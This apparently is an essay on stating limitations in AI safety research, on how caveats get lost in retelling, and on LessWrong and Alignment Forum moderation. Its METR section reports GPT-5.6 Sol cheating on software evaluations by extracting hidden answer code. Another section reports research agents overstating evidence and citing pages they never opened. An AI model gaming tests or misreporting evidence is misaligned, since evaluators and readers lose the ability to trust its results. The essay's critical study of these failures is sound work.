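Authors should also separate what they observed from how they interpret it. Nanda recommends tracking which results came before the claim and which came after, since a claim invented to fit the data hasn't been tested yet. Even a successful prediction can mislead. In one of his own projects, he worked out which algorithm a small neural network should follow before his team had its main evidence, and he felt very confident in it. Later researchers found that the network was doing something different, though it involved the same branch of mathematics.

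The ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for Association for Computational Linguistics conferences, lists speculation presented as a conclusion among the common faults its reviewers should look for. Authors must support every claim with evidence or argument, or clearly mark it as conjecture. Separating supported claims from conjecture protects the sound part of a paper if the rest fails, as the explanation for Burns and colleagues' accuracy figures did.

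### What belongs in a limitations section

*REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022), a guide to writing about the limitations of machine-learning research, defines a limitation as a drawback in the design or execution of research that may affect its findings and claims. Harm that someone might do with the results is a separate subject, which authors usually discuss under "broader impacts".

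Smith and colleagues cite Lingard and Watling, who distinguish three ways of writing limitations sections. In a confession, authors beg reviewers to forgive the flaws. In a dismissal, they mention the flaws only to play them down. In a reflection, they explain the uncertainty and assumptions behind the work and how these affect it. Smith and colleagues prefer reflection but say confession and dismissal are common.

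Four steps adapted from Ross and Zaidi's proposal for medical studies are meant to help authors reflect on a limitation. The author says where the limitation arose, explains its possible effect on the findings, describes an alternative approach and why the team didn't take it, and reports anything the team did to reduce the problem. "We tested only one model" covers just the first step. The author would still have to say whether the effect might vanish in other models, why the team didn't test any, and whether it did anything to compensate.

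For an experiment in AI safety, readers mainly need to know:

- which models, data and settings the team tested;
- how what the team measured differs from the concept in the claim;
- which other explanations would fit the results;
- which checks the team could have run but didn't;
- what result would make the team change its conclusion.

The last item takes the most thought because the team has to work out what its claim predicts. If they can't name any such result, the claim is probably too vague.

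Some of this also belongs in the abstract, which should state what the team tested, the main result, and any measurement problem or rival explanation that would change the meaning of the claim. The main text can usually cover checks the team didn't run, unless the headline claim depends on one. According to Smith and colleagues, some biomedical journals and other venues already require limitations in the abstract. Nanda suggests using the abstract's last sentence or two to state the standard of evidence, for example whether the work is a preliminary step or shows that people should use a method in practice. He notes that many people read a paper's abstract, but someone reads the whole paper only occasionally.

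### Rewriting "Models hide their goals"

Suppose a team publishes a post titled "Models hide their goals". The team prompted one chat model to promote a company's premium plan and to keep its instructions private. A scripted customer then asked whether the assistant had any aim besides helping. In 12 of 200 trials the model denied having one, and the team labelled those answers deceptive. In the other 188 it either admitted promoting the plan or declined to answer.

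The rate is 12/200, or 6%. To show how much chance could have affected it, the team can calculate a 95% confidence interval with the Clopper–Pearson method, which the ACL Rolling Review suggests in its research checklist. Let *X* be the number of denials in 200 independent trials. The lower limit is the denial rate at which 12 or more denials would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 12 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

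P(*X* ≥ 12, if the rate is the lower limit) = 0.025

P(*X* ≤ 12, if the rate is the upper limit) = 0.025

Solving these gives an interval from 3.1% to 10.2%. A common shortcut, 0.06 ± 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 200), gives 2.7% to 9.3%. It is less accurate here because it treats the uncertainty as symmetrical, which is wrong for a rate so close to zero.

The interval applies only to this model with this prompt. Another model might never deny its goal, or always deny it, and we couldn't tell which from 200 trials of the first model. The interval also doesn't account for labelling mistakes. If the team misreads 3% of honest answers as denials, 200 honest answers would produce 6 false alarms on average, half of the 12.

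A better title would be "One chat model sometimes denied a sales goal that we told it to keep private". The abstract could then read:

> We gave one chat model a sales goal and told it to keep its instructions private. When a scripted customer asked the model whether it had any aim besides helping, it said no in 12 of 200 trials (6%, 95% interval 3.1% to 10.2%). We used a single prompt and ran no trials without the sales goal or the privacy instruction. We therefore can't tell whether the model was concealing its goal, obeying the instruction or giving a stock reply.

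The table sets a full limitations section for this post beside a boilerplate one.

| | Boilerplate | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| What the team tested | "We tested a limited number of models and settings." | "We tested one version of one model, with one prompt and one scripted question. Other models might answer differently, and so might this one if we changed the wording." |
| Measure and concept | "Deception is a complex concept." | "We counted false denials. Hiding a goal also implies an intention to mislead, which we didn't measure. We didn't count refusals to answer, although a refusal can also keep a goal hidden. The goal came from our prompt, so we learned nothing about goals that a model might acquire in training." |
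| Rival explanations | "Other factors may have influenced the results." | "The model may have been obeying the privacy instruction, or giving a stock reply such as 'I'm just here to help'. Some of the 12 denials may be labelling mistakes." |
| Checks not run | "Further experiments would be valuable." | "We didn't ask the question without the sales goal, or with the goal but without the privacy instruction. One of us labelled all the answers, knowing what we hoped to find, and nobody checked the labels." |
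| What would change the conclusion | "Future work may refine our findings." | "If the model gives the same reply about as often when it has no sales goal, we will withdraw the suggestion that it was hiding one. If the denials stop when we remove the privacy instruction, we will describe them as instruction-following." |

Every sentence in the boilerplate column is true but would fit almost any paper. The full version gives a critic something to check and shows what work is missing. Two control experiments of 200 trials each would probably take an afternoon. If the model never gave the stock reply in 200 trials without a sales goal, the 95% interval for that control would be 0% to 1.8%, entirely below the original interval of 3.1% to 10.2%. If it gave the stock reply four times, the interval would be 0.5% to 5.0%, which overlaps the original, and the team would need more trials to be confident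 of a difference.

When checks take that little effort, the team should run them instead of listing them as limitations. Nanda gives the same advice to authors who notice a possible flaw, and says he generally stops reading a bold paper once he finds a hole the authors haven't checked.

### What conferences require

When Smith and colleagues published their guide in 2022, they knew of no major machine-learning venue that required a limitations section. ACL made one mandatory at its main conference in 2023, and the ACL Rolling Review has required one since its December 2023 cycle. Under the Rolling Review's current rules, the section must be titled "Limitations" and come before the references, and it doesn't count towards the page limit. Papers without one can be desk-rejected, usually when an editor first checks them before review, and reviewers flag any that the editors missed.

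Authors may not introduce new methods, analysis or results in a limitations section, and the ACL Rolling Review bans new experiments and figures there in its submission checklist. These rules stop authors from using the section to get around the page limit. The control experiments for the invented post would therefore belong in the main text, where reviewers would expect evidence.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS encourages a separate limitations section and requires a completed checklist of 16 questions. It desk-rejects papers without the checklist. For the first question, authors say whether the claims in their abstract and introduction match the results, including how far those results are likely to generalise. NeurIPS also expects the abstract and introduction to state important assumptions and limitations.

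The second question on the NeurIPS checklist is about whether the paper discusses its limitations. "No" means that the paper has limitations but the authors haven't discussed them, while "not applicable" means that it has none, which would be hard to defend for an experiment. Answering "no" doesn't automatically lead to rejection if the authors justify it. NeurIPS publishes the completed checklist with each accepted paper, so readers can compare the answers with the text.

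*REAL ML* is a voluntary guide to help machine-learning researchers discuss the limitations of their work. Smith and colleagues started with lists of common types of limitation, the decisions that tend to cause them, and questions for authors, which they revised with 30 researchers. They interviewed 20 machine-learning researchers, who tried the guide on their own papers, and six researchers from neighbouring fields. Four more machine-learning researchers answered a survey. Smith and colleagues report early signs that the guide may make researchers feel better prepared and more willing to discuss limitations. They recruited mainly through social media, which they acknowledge may have attracted people who already liked the idea. Feeling prepared is also weaker evidence that the guide works than a comparison of limitations sections written with and without it would be.

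| | ACL Rolling Review | NeurIPS | *REAL ML* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Submission rule | Compulsory checklist | Voluntary guide |
| Separate limitations section | Required | Encouraged | Help with writing one |
| If authors don't discuss limitations | Desk rejection for a missing section | Authors answer "no" and justify it | No penalty |
| Limitations in the abstract and introduction | Reviewers look for important ones | Authors should include important ones | No rule |

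The ACL rule is the strictest, but an editor can enforce it only by checking that the section exists, so the text in the boilerplate column would pass. NeurIPS's first question targets overclaiming better because it concerns the sentences most people read, but authors answer it themselves, and those who believe their own title will answer "yes". In both systems, reviewers have to judge whether the authors have been candid. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers to watch for authors who test models of one size and then make claims about language models in general.

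None of these rules covers posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, but forum authors can still use the questions, and they have no page limit.

### Objections

Careful wording can obscure the point. If every sentence contains "may" or "potentially", readers can't tell which doubts are serious, and the author can never be wrong. But an author can limit a claim without making it vague. "The model denied its sales goal in 12 of 200 trials" is more definite than "models hide their goals" and easier to defend. It's also longer and less memorable, so fewer people may click on it. An author can reduce this problem by stating the finding in one plain sentence and the main limitation in the next.

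Many researchers also fear that reviewers will use admitted limitations as reasons to reject a paper. Smith and colleagues found signs of this fear in their own study, and they cite a paper by Puhan and colleagues on a similar belief among biomedical researchers that, beyond some level of openness, the chance of acceptance falls, perhaps to zero. Conference organisers have responded with instructions to reviewers. NeurIPS tells them not to penalise honesty about limitations, and its 2026 track for evaluations and datasets says that authors should generally be "rewarded rather than punished" for it. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers that they should not simply copy the authors' stated limitations into their list of weaknesses, and that they must give reasons if they think a limitation invalidates the work.

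These instructions show what the organisers want, but reviewers may not follow them. ACL's 2023 organisers mentioned many complaints about reviewers who had treated suggestions as weaknesses. Nanda isn't sure whether admitting limitations up front makes a paper easier or harder to publish, though he thinks better of papers that do it and expects other competent researchers to recognise hype. A compulsory limitations section should help somewhat, since an honest author no longer stands out by having one, but it can't stop a less honest author from listing only harmless limitations. Authors also have less reason to fear admitting limitations on a forum, where an established user can post without a reviewer's approval, although a modest title may still lose them readers.

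A list of caveats can even make overclaiming easier, because an author can write a dramatic abstract and, when someone objects, point to a paragraph near the end that concedes the objection. ACL's rule arguably makes this more tempting by giving authors unlimited space for limitations at the back of the paper. Nanda tells authors that the main sentence of an abstract will have to lose some nuance, and that this is OK. That seems right when the missing detail wouldn't change how readers understand the claim. In the invented post it would, because readers would understand "hide" quite differently if they knew the team had told the model to keep its instructions private.

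Authors can test whether a title overstates a result by putting the most serious limitation directly after it. "Models hide their goals. We tested one model, and it may have been following our instructions" sounds absurd, so the title has to change. A revised title that mentions the single model and the instructions passes the test.

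## Whether stated limitations change what readers believe

A limitations section can correct an overclaim only if authors name the flaws that matter, readers take them into account, and people who pass the result on mention them too. Researchers have studied all three conditions, mostly in medicine, journalism and computational linguistics, but not on the forums.

### Which limitations authors disclose

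In 2007 John Ioannidis searched 400 papers from six leading scientific journals and found that 17% mentioned at least one limitation. His automated search probably missed many. For *All That Glitters Isn't Gold* (2013), ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues had pairs of reviewers read 300 biomedical papers from 30 journals. They found at least one stated limitation in 73% of the papers, and a median of three in those that stated any.

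Only 16 of the 300 papers mentioned a limitation in the abstract, where most readers would see it. Of the 219 papers that acknowledged one anywhere, 183 (84%) didn't temper their conclusions because of it. Some of the limitations were presumably too minor to affect the conclusions, but it's hard to believe that this was true in all 183 papers.

Peer review seems to improve discussions of limitations a little. Ter Riet and colleagues cite a study that rated manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 34 aspects of quality. The discussion of limitations was the weakest aspect on submission. It improved more than most during review but was still among the weaker ones afterwards.

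Computational linguistics offers a larger test because its main conferences made limitations sections compulsory. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) analysed these sections in 16,067 papers from two of the conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2020 and 2025. Before the rule, fewer than 10% of papers had one. The share rose to 97.8% at EMNLP 2022, where the rule first applied, and reached 100% by EMNLP 2025.

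Authors complied with the rule but wrote short limitations sections. The median section has stayed between 138 and 150 words since the rule took effect, while the average number of different kinds of limitation rose from 1.6 at ACL 2020 to 3.0 at EMNLP 2025. That leaves about 50 words for each kind, hardly enough to describe a flaw, explain its effect on the findings and say what the team did about it.

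The limitations that authors admit have also changed. About 30% of limitations sections mentioned a narrow scope, such as testing only small models, in 2020, and over 65% did in 2025. Mentions of limitations in the method itself fell sharply after 2021. The rule may have pushed authors towards admitting a narrow scope because it is the safest limitation to admit, since every study has a limited scope. But Thaeprasit and colleagues don't claim that the rule caused the change, because large language models came to dominate the field in the same years and gave authors new reasons to mention scope.

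The researchers also looked at what authors write just before and after a limitation. When the next statement wasn't another limitation, it was about future work 40.2% of the time, compared with 32.8% when the researchers shuffled the order at random. Boasts about strong results also came just before a limitation more often than chance would predict. The differences are modest, and a promise of future work can be sincere. But in 2025, 90 papers had a limitations section that contained no explicit limitation. In some of them, the authors wrote only that they might extend the work to other cases, without admitting that the current study had left those cases out.

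Papers with company backing may disclose less about their limitations. ter Riet and colleagues found that industry-supported biomedical papers used fewer expressions of uncertainty, and that the gap was smaller but still present after adjusting for differences such as study design and journal. Among ACL and EMNLP papers, 56.6% of those written entirely at large companies reported a narrow scope, compared with 63.6% of those with no large-company author. This difference may simply reflect broader studies, since the companies may have had the computing power to test more models.

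Audits like these can count only the limitations that authors chose to state. Finding the ones they left out would require comparing their list with an independent one. *BAGELS* (2025) provides material for this by combining authors' stated limitations with reviewers' comments on 2,802 NeurIPS papers. It includes the reviews on the grounds that reviewers frequently identify weaknesses that authors don't mention. Even an exact overlap rate would be hard to interpret, though, because reviewers have little reason to repeat a flaw that the authors have already admitted, and some of their criticisms are wrong. A language model can't easily supply the independent list either. According to *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026), models asked directly for a paper's limitations often give vague criticisms that would fit many papers, or repeat the authors' own.

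### How readers respond to caveats

A caveat can change what readers think of a finding and of its author. Ideally, it reduces unwarranted confidence in the finding without reducing their trust in the author.

In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014) tested whether stating limitations changes readers' confidence in the results. They took 30 abstracts that favoured some treatment and made two versions of each, one with a limitations section of up to two sentences and one without. Each of 300 clinicians who had published clinical trials read one abstract and rated their confidence in its results from 0 to 10. The average rating was 4.4 with the limitations section and 4.6 without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 0.4, so a large effect is unlikely.

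That should reassure authors who worry about losing their readers' confidence, but discourage anyone who hopes a limitations section will correct an overclaim. However, the added text was short, and the researchers left the conclusion after it unchanged. One abstract still concluded that the treatment "significantly increases" the chance of a response, right after a warning that the studies were small and unblinded and that two had closed early. The clinicians may also have already assumed such flaws, since they gave less than 5 out of 10 even when the abstract didn't mention them.

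Experiments with the general public have paid more attention to trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website. People noticed when a figure came with stated uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) reports on 10,519 people in several countries who were given Covid-19 statistics with or without a numerical range. The range slightly reduced trust in the statistic and had no effect on trust in the source. If researchers respond similarly, an author loses less trust by writing "6%, 95% interval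 3.1% to 10.2%" than by writing that a model "may sometimes" mislead people.

It may also matter who points out the limitation. In an experiment that Jakob Jensen published in 2008, readers of news stories about cancer research trusted the scientists more when the story reported limitations and attributed them to the scientists themselves. Other experiments found that caveats had no effect on scientists' credibility, so stating limitations may not always increase trust, but there's little sign that it reduces it. Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues ran a follow-up with four stories and 1,082 participants. *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research* reports that people who read the version with caveats were less fatalistic about cancer. Bott and colleagues reported in 2019 that caveats in science news conveyed caution without making readers less interested, so forum authors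 may be able to use more modest titles without losing readers' interest.

### How reviewers respond

Reviewers have more power over an author than ordinary readers do, but there is less evidence about how they respond to stated limitations. Conference records can't easily show whether reviewers penalize authors for being candid. ACL now requires a limitations section in every paper, so acceptance rates can't show whether having one helps. Comparing papers by how much their authors admit wouldn't work well either, because papers whose authors admit serious flaws may have more of them.

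*Style over Substance?* (2026), the closest experiment, used AI reviewers. Researchers rewrote 504 ICLR submissions, half of them accepted and half rejected, to sound more or less confident, and had three language models score the results. Adding hedges to a confident version lowered the scores from all three models. Adding words that express certainty didn't reliably raise scores, and it lowered them when the text was already full of hedges.

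This penalty is for cautious wording, which isn't quite the same as disclosing flaws. Human reviewers might respond differently, and nobody seems to have run the same test on them. Researchers could also test whether instructions help by comparing AI reviewers' scores with and without NeurIPS's advice to reward authors for being open about limitations. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, includes a prompt with that advice.

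### What gets lost in retelling

Many people learn about a paper secondhand. Jensen (2007), in *Simplifying Science*, wrote that news coverage of research routinely omits caveats and limitations. Authors and press offices have some influence over this. Sumner and colleagues found in 2016 that news stories contained more caveats when the press release included them.

Language models now do much of the retelling of research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared about 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the researchers had. A model might, for example, turn "the drug helped patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients". Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The odds of overgeneralising were 4.85 times as high for the models as for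 human summarisers (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

In the abstract, Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which is a slight overclaim. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of human summaries overgeneralised, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.85 gives odds of 1.21 for the models, which is a probability of 55%, or less than three times as likely. Utrecht University's press office made the result sound stronger still by opening *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* with the worst result, inaccurate conclusions in "up to 73 per cent" of cases, instead of the typical one.

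Language models may drop qualifications because they give them little weight. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that models rated unqualified statements, such as "exercise improves memory", more highly than laypeople or scientists did. The paper says only that this may be linked to overgeneralised summaries.

The problem persists in current models. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that search for sources and write a report with citations. A language model compared each report's main claims with the evidence in the documents it cited, and scored them from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more meant that the claim was materially stronger than the evidence. On every set of questions, at least 22% of each system's claims scored 3 or more, and for Gemini Deep Research 85–93%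 did. A human annotator who checked a sample of these scores agreed with only 62% of them, so the exact rates are uncertain. In one of the clearer cases, a report said that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem that, according to the sources, it only reduces.

The systems often hadn't opened the pages they cited. On one set of questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, and a system that reads only those is unlikely to see a limitations section at the end of a paper.

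Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of materially overstated claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The documents or the instructions alone helped much less. Authors can't control how other people prompt a model, which is another reason to put the main caveat in the abstract.

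### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for ten hours.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and found that the model often cheated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate then depended on how METR scored such attempts:

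| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and 270 hours is far beyond the range where it trusts its tests. METR didn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models at software and research tasks.

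Press coverage generally reported the main caveat well. R&D World printed all three estimates and the very wide interval around the 71-hour one, and quoted METR's disclaimer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) put the problem in its headline. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* also quoted the disclaimer, but first used the 11.3-hour estimate to rank Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The interval around that estimate, 5 to 40 hours, is too wide to support much of a ranking.

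News coverage reported a smaller caveat less fully. METR wrote that it had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness, the software that lets the model take actions. It added that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The Decoder reported METR's doubts about the time horizon in *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, but the full headline claimed that Sol cheats "more than any model before it". R&D World limited the comparison to public models METR had evaluated but left out the harness. In both versions, a result from one test set-up reads more like a general fact about the model.

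The difference probably comes from how METR presented the two caveats. It made the failure to measure Sol its central finding, gave three incompatible figures and rejected all of them in one quotable sentence. A journalist could hardly report a single number after that, and the failed measurement was itself a good story. The caveat about the harness was a few words at the end of a long sentence, and the story worked without it. Four articles are too few to prove this explanation, and METR's case is unusual because most researchers' caveats spoil the story they want to tell.

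### Readers on the forums

Nobody seems to have traced METR's figures through posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, or to have run any of these experiments on readers of those sites. The closest comparison is probably the clinicians in the trial by Yavchitz and colleagues, who were specialists reading about research in their own profession. Their response suggests experts may barely react to a short, familiar caveat.

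But the clinicians read one abstract, with the authors' names removed and nobody to discuss it with. Forum readers usually know who wrote a post and may remember the author's earlier mistakes. They can also read the comments, where a critic can bring up a limitation that the author buried. Forum readers could therefore give an author's caveats more weight, or they could ignore them and wait for someone else's. The studies of public trust are a weaker guide, because their participants judged news and official statistics rather than whether an argument holds up.

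The findings on language models probably carry over more directly. A researcher who asks an AI agent to survey work on sandbagging is using the same kind of system that Singha Roy and colleagues tested. An epistemic status may have an advantage here because it is at the top of a post, where a search snippet is more likely to include it, but nobody has tested that either.

A forum could test whether epistemic statuses change what readers believe by hiding the status on a new post from half its readers, then asking all of them how likely they think the main claim is to replicate and how much they trust the author. Yavchitz and colleagues calculated that they needed 266 participants to detect a one-point difference on their ten-point scale. LessWrong could probably find that many readers, but 266 would be a large share of the several hundred researchers who had contributed to the Alignment Forum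 by 2021.

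## Who may post and how posts are promoted

LessWrong's staff must approve newcomers' posts before forum readers can see them. A small group of members and administrators decides which LessWrong posts also appear on the Alignment Forum.

### Getting a post onto the Alignment Forum

The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) gives the rules for posting. About 50 to 100 members can post and comment without review, and their posts and comments automatically appear on LessWrong too. Everyone else has two ways to get their work onto the forum.

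The older route is to post on LessWrong and hope that a member or an administrator promotes it. The author still owns the promoted post and can reply to comments on the Alignment Forum, even without being a member.

Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit work to the Alignment Forum directly:

1. The post goes live on LessWrong, where anyone can comment on it and the author can keep editing it.
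2. It also enters a review queue for the Alignment Forum.
3. Administrators decide within three days whether to accept it. They can take the LessWrong discussion into account, and if several members are already discussing the post, it probably belongs on the Forum.
4. If they reject it, they give the author at least a one-sentence explanation, and the post stays on LessWrong.

Ruben Bloom repeats the three-day promise in *AF Non Member Submission Success*, a notice that appears when someone submits this way, and tells authors where to find their pending submissions. LessWrong has since tightened its review of newcomers, so someone's first post may have to wait there too.

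Becoming a member of the Alignment Forum is much harder than having one post promoted to it. The team usually invites people only after several existing members are excited about their work, so doing good alignment research professionally isn't enough. The best way to get members excited is to write LessWrong posts that they keep promoting.

The bar for membership is this high because members can promote other people's work, so a careless member could add far more bad posts to the Forum than a careless author could write. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, has compared membership to editing a journal or sitting on a conference committee. In 2021 he said that most people with posts on the Forum weren't members.

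Few members seem to do much curating, though. Habryka said that a handful of them did almost all the promoting. Another member had promoted the occasional comment but never anyone else's post, and was surprised to hear curation described as part of the role. A good LessWrong post could therefore never reach the Forum because none of the active curators saw it. The submission queue should reduce this problem, because an administrator has to decide on each submission.

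### The 2021 membership dispute

The queue followed a public complaint from a doctoral student who worked on interpretability. He had applied for membership twice in 2020 and once more by April 2021, and never received a reply. He and a member had written a long review of interpretability research that summarized 70 papers. The member posted it on the Alignment Forum and a moderator added the student as co-author, but he still couldn't answer comments on it there. A moderator offered to promote any replies he wrote on the LessWrong copy.

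After the review came out, his co-author asked the moderators about membership again. One replied that they wouldn't admit him. It turned out that nobody was responsible for admissions, and that this moderator was reluctant to decide alone.

The student accepted that the Forum needed a standard, but objected that applicants couldn't find out what it was or challenge a decision. He had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference, and discuss it there, than to get his review onto the Forum. He also worried that academics who already considered AI safety a fringe subject might think even less of it if they had to post on a site about rationality before joining its main forum.

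Habryka apologised, called the co-author problem a bug and promised to fix it. He explained that moderators used applications to help decide whom to invite in the next round and didn't treat them as requests that needed an answer, which the form hadn't made clear. But he defended the closed membership. Almost all the researchers the team consulted when setting up the Forum said they wouldn't want to take part in an open one, because most open forums were so poor, and the Forum appealed to them almost entirely because of its restrictions.

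He also thought the obvious alternatives would take too much staff time or upset too many authors. Trial memberships would take up a lot of moderators' time, and people who lost access at the end would be angrier than if they had never had it. With a queue that hid posts until they were approved, authors might spend dozens of hours writing and then wait days to learn that nobody would see the result. Giving feedback on every submission would take two or three full-time staff. Under the existing system, authors reached LessWrong's readers immediately and could treat promotion as a bonus.

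These are good reasons not to hide posts while they wait, but they don't justify giving authors no explanation. The student suggested a one-sentence reason, and argued that people wouldn't resent its brevity if they knew in advance not to expect more. The queue that opened that August was a sensible compromise because it kept posts visible on LessWrong during the review and gave rejected authors a one-sentence reason.

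The exchange also showed how the Forum might wrongly exclude a whole group of researchers. Habryka said the team had considered the student and decided he didn't yet meet the bar. But he added that the moderators might have a blind spot about interpretability, since much of that work appeared in computer science journals and he hadn't followed it closely. He said he might feel silly about the decision if the policy changed. Reading each application more carefully wouldn't fix such a mistake if none of the readers knew the subject.

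Someone who had helped design the Forum thought the membership standard was vague partly because it's hard to specify in advance who will make a good member. The designers had hoped to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible, but this person thought that obviously wasn't working. In another thread, a newly approved member asked why the moderators had let them in. The moderator listed several routes, including having comments promoted, attending certain events, and being someone whose name and work the moderator recognised. Recognition favours people who already have connections, and the student had warned that the Forum could look like an old boys' club.

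### How LessWrong tightened its own review

Until 2023, LessWrong accepted most posts that were reasonably well written or simply earnest. Moderators often approved posts they thought were poor and then downvoted them. In April 2023, the team announced stricter moderation in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. Many new users were arriving to talk about AI, and fewer of them shared the site's background in rationality. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* had also brought people who wanted to tell users that they were a doomsday cult. The team debated whether activity would double or grow fivefold by the end of the year.

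Two changes were due almost immediately. Users would need a small amount of karma to vote, and newcomers' comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them.

Bloom set out the reasoning in *LW moderation my current thoughts and questions* (LessWrong, 2023). He ranked contributions from Level 0 (spam) to Level 7 (work by the very top researchers). The site had been accepting Level 2 and above. Level 3 contributions didn't seem very wrong or confused, and Level 4 contributions went beyond introductory questions. He expected to raise the minimum to between 2.5 and 4, and would consider raising it further if many more people arrived.

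It may seem unfair that a post's chances should depend on how many other people are posting, but there is a simple argument for it. Suppose a moderator thinks a post has probability *p* of being good. Publishing a good post is worth *V* to readers, and publishing a bad one costs them *C*. The moderator should publish when the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost:

*pV* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*V* + *C*)

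If a good post does five times as much good as a bad post does harm, the moderator should publish anything with more than a 1 in 6 chance (about 17%) of being good. Bloom essentially argued that *C*, the harm done by a bad post, rises with volume, because a site can absorb a few bad posts but many of them ruin its conversations. If *C* triples, the threshold rises to 3/8, or 37.5%, and the moderator should reject a post with a 25% chance of being good, which would have met the original threshold.

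LessWrong's moderators describe a first post as something like an admissions essay. They want the main point within about three sentences, and they are more likely to reject fiction and long manifestos. They hold AI posts to a higher standard than most because they receive so many. They suggested that anyone whose AI post fell short do about 16 hours of background reading and spend four hours thinking about one unanswered question before writing another post.

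When moderators reject a post, they can choose from standard reasons, such as muddled reasoning or ignoring earlier discussion, and add their own comments. The post then goes on the site's public list of rejected content. According to LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*, anyone who disagrees with a decision can message the team, raise it in the monthly open thread or write a post about it. The moderators acknowledge that they often disagree among themselves.

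Rejecting a bad post can be kinder to the writer than publishing it. One newcomer whose first posts drew downvotes and criticism told Bloom that a clear rejection with some friendly advice would have been much less jarring. Rejection also saves readers the trouble of opening the post to vote it down.

The main danger is that moderators will reject good work because it takes too long to assess. Raemon prefers newcomers to post something other than fiction first, because a moderator can't tell from a few paragraphs whether a story is any good and doesn't have time to finish it. Long research papers have a similar problem. In a public notice on one rejected post, LessWrong moderators said they receive AI essays and papers every day and can't review them all thoroughly. They recommended a short piece built around the author's strongest argument, while acknowledging that academic norms are different.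 An academic could therefore have a careful 30-page paper rejected when a two-page summary would have been accepted, although the summary is easy to write if they read the notice and try again.

LessWrong also bars first-time writers from using any AI-written text in their submissions.

### Automatic rate limits

Users who get past this first review still can't post as often as they like. In mid-2023 LessWrong began to limit users automatically according to the votes they receive. Total karma is a user's net score from all votes, while recent karma covers only other people's votes on the user's last 20 posts and comments. These were the main limits in January 2025:

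| Condition | Different downvoters needed | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | None | 3 comments a day, 2 posts a week |
| Total karma −1 or lower | None | 1 comment a day, 1 post every two weeks |
| Recent karma 1 or lower, total below 2,000 | None | 3 comments a day |
| Recent karma −1 or lower | 3 | 1 comment an hour |
| Recent karma −5 or lower | 4 | 1 comment a day |
| Recent karma −15 or lower | 4 | 1 post a week |
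| Recent karma −30 or lower, total −1 or lower | 5 | 1 post every two weeks |
| Recent karma −60 or lower, total −1 or lower | 5 | 1 post every four weeks |

Raemon, who designed the system for LessWrong, later added that the escalating limits now apply only to users with negative total karma, to avoid limiting people by mistake. Several of the published entries still lack that condition.

The minimum number of downvoters is supposed to stop one angry person from restricting an opponent, but it doesn't work very well. Suppose a user's last 20 comments have a combined score of 4, and three people have each downvoted one of them, perhaps for trivial reasons. The user then gets into an argument, and the other person's strong downvote takes off 6 points. Recent karma falls to −2, and with three downvoters already counted, the published rules allow the user only one comment an hour.

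A regular commenter complained about being limited by the system and sarcastically advised others to fill their recent history with comments that nobody would bother to vote on. Raemon agreed that people who write a lot collect downvoters even when readers like most of what they write, and thought the system probably shouldn't have limited this user. Another user had to wait a week before replying in the same discussion. A member of the team called such a harsh limit after a single exchange "quite bad".

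Correct technical claims are especially vulnerable to downvotes on a site where specialists discuss AI safety with a general audience, since voters may not understand them. Raemon accepted this but had no simple solution, because confused people also write comments that look technical, and too many of those might drive away people doing real work.

A rate limit does less damage than a ban because the user can still post and may regain the lost karma, but moderators may therefore use it more readily. Bloom worried that some limits were about 80% as severe as a ban but didn't feel that severe to the moderators imposing them.

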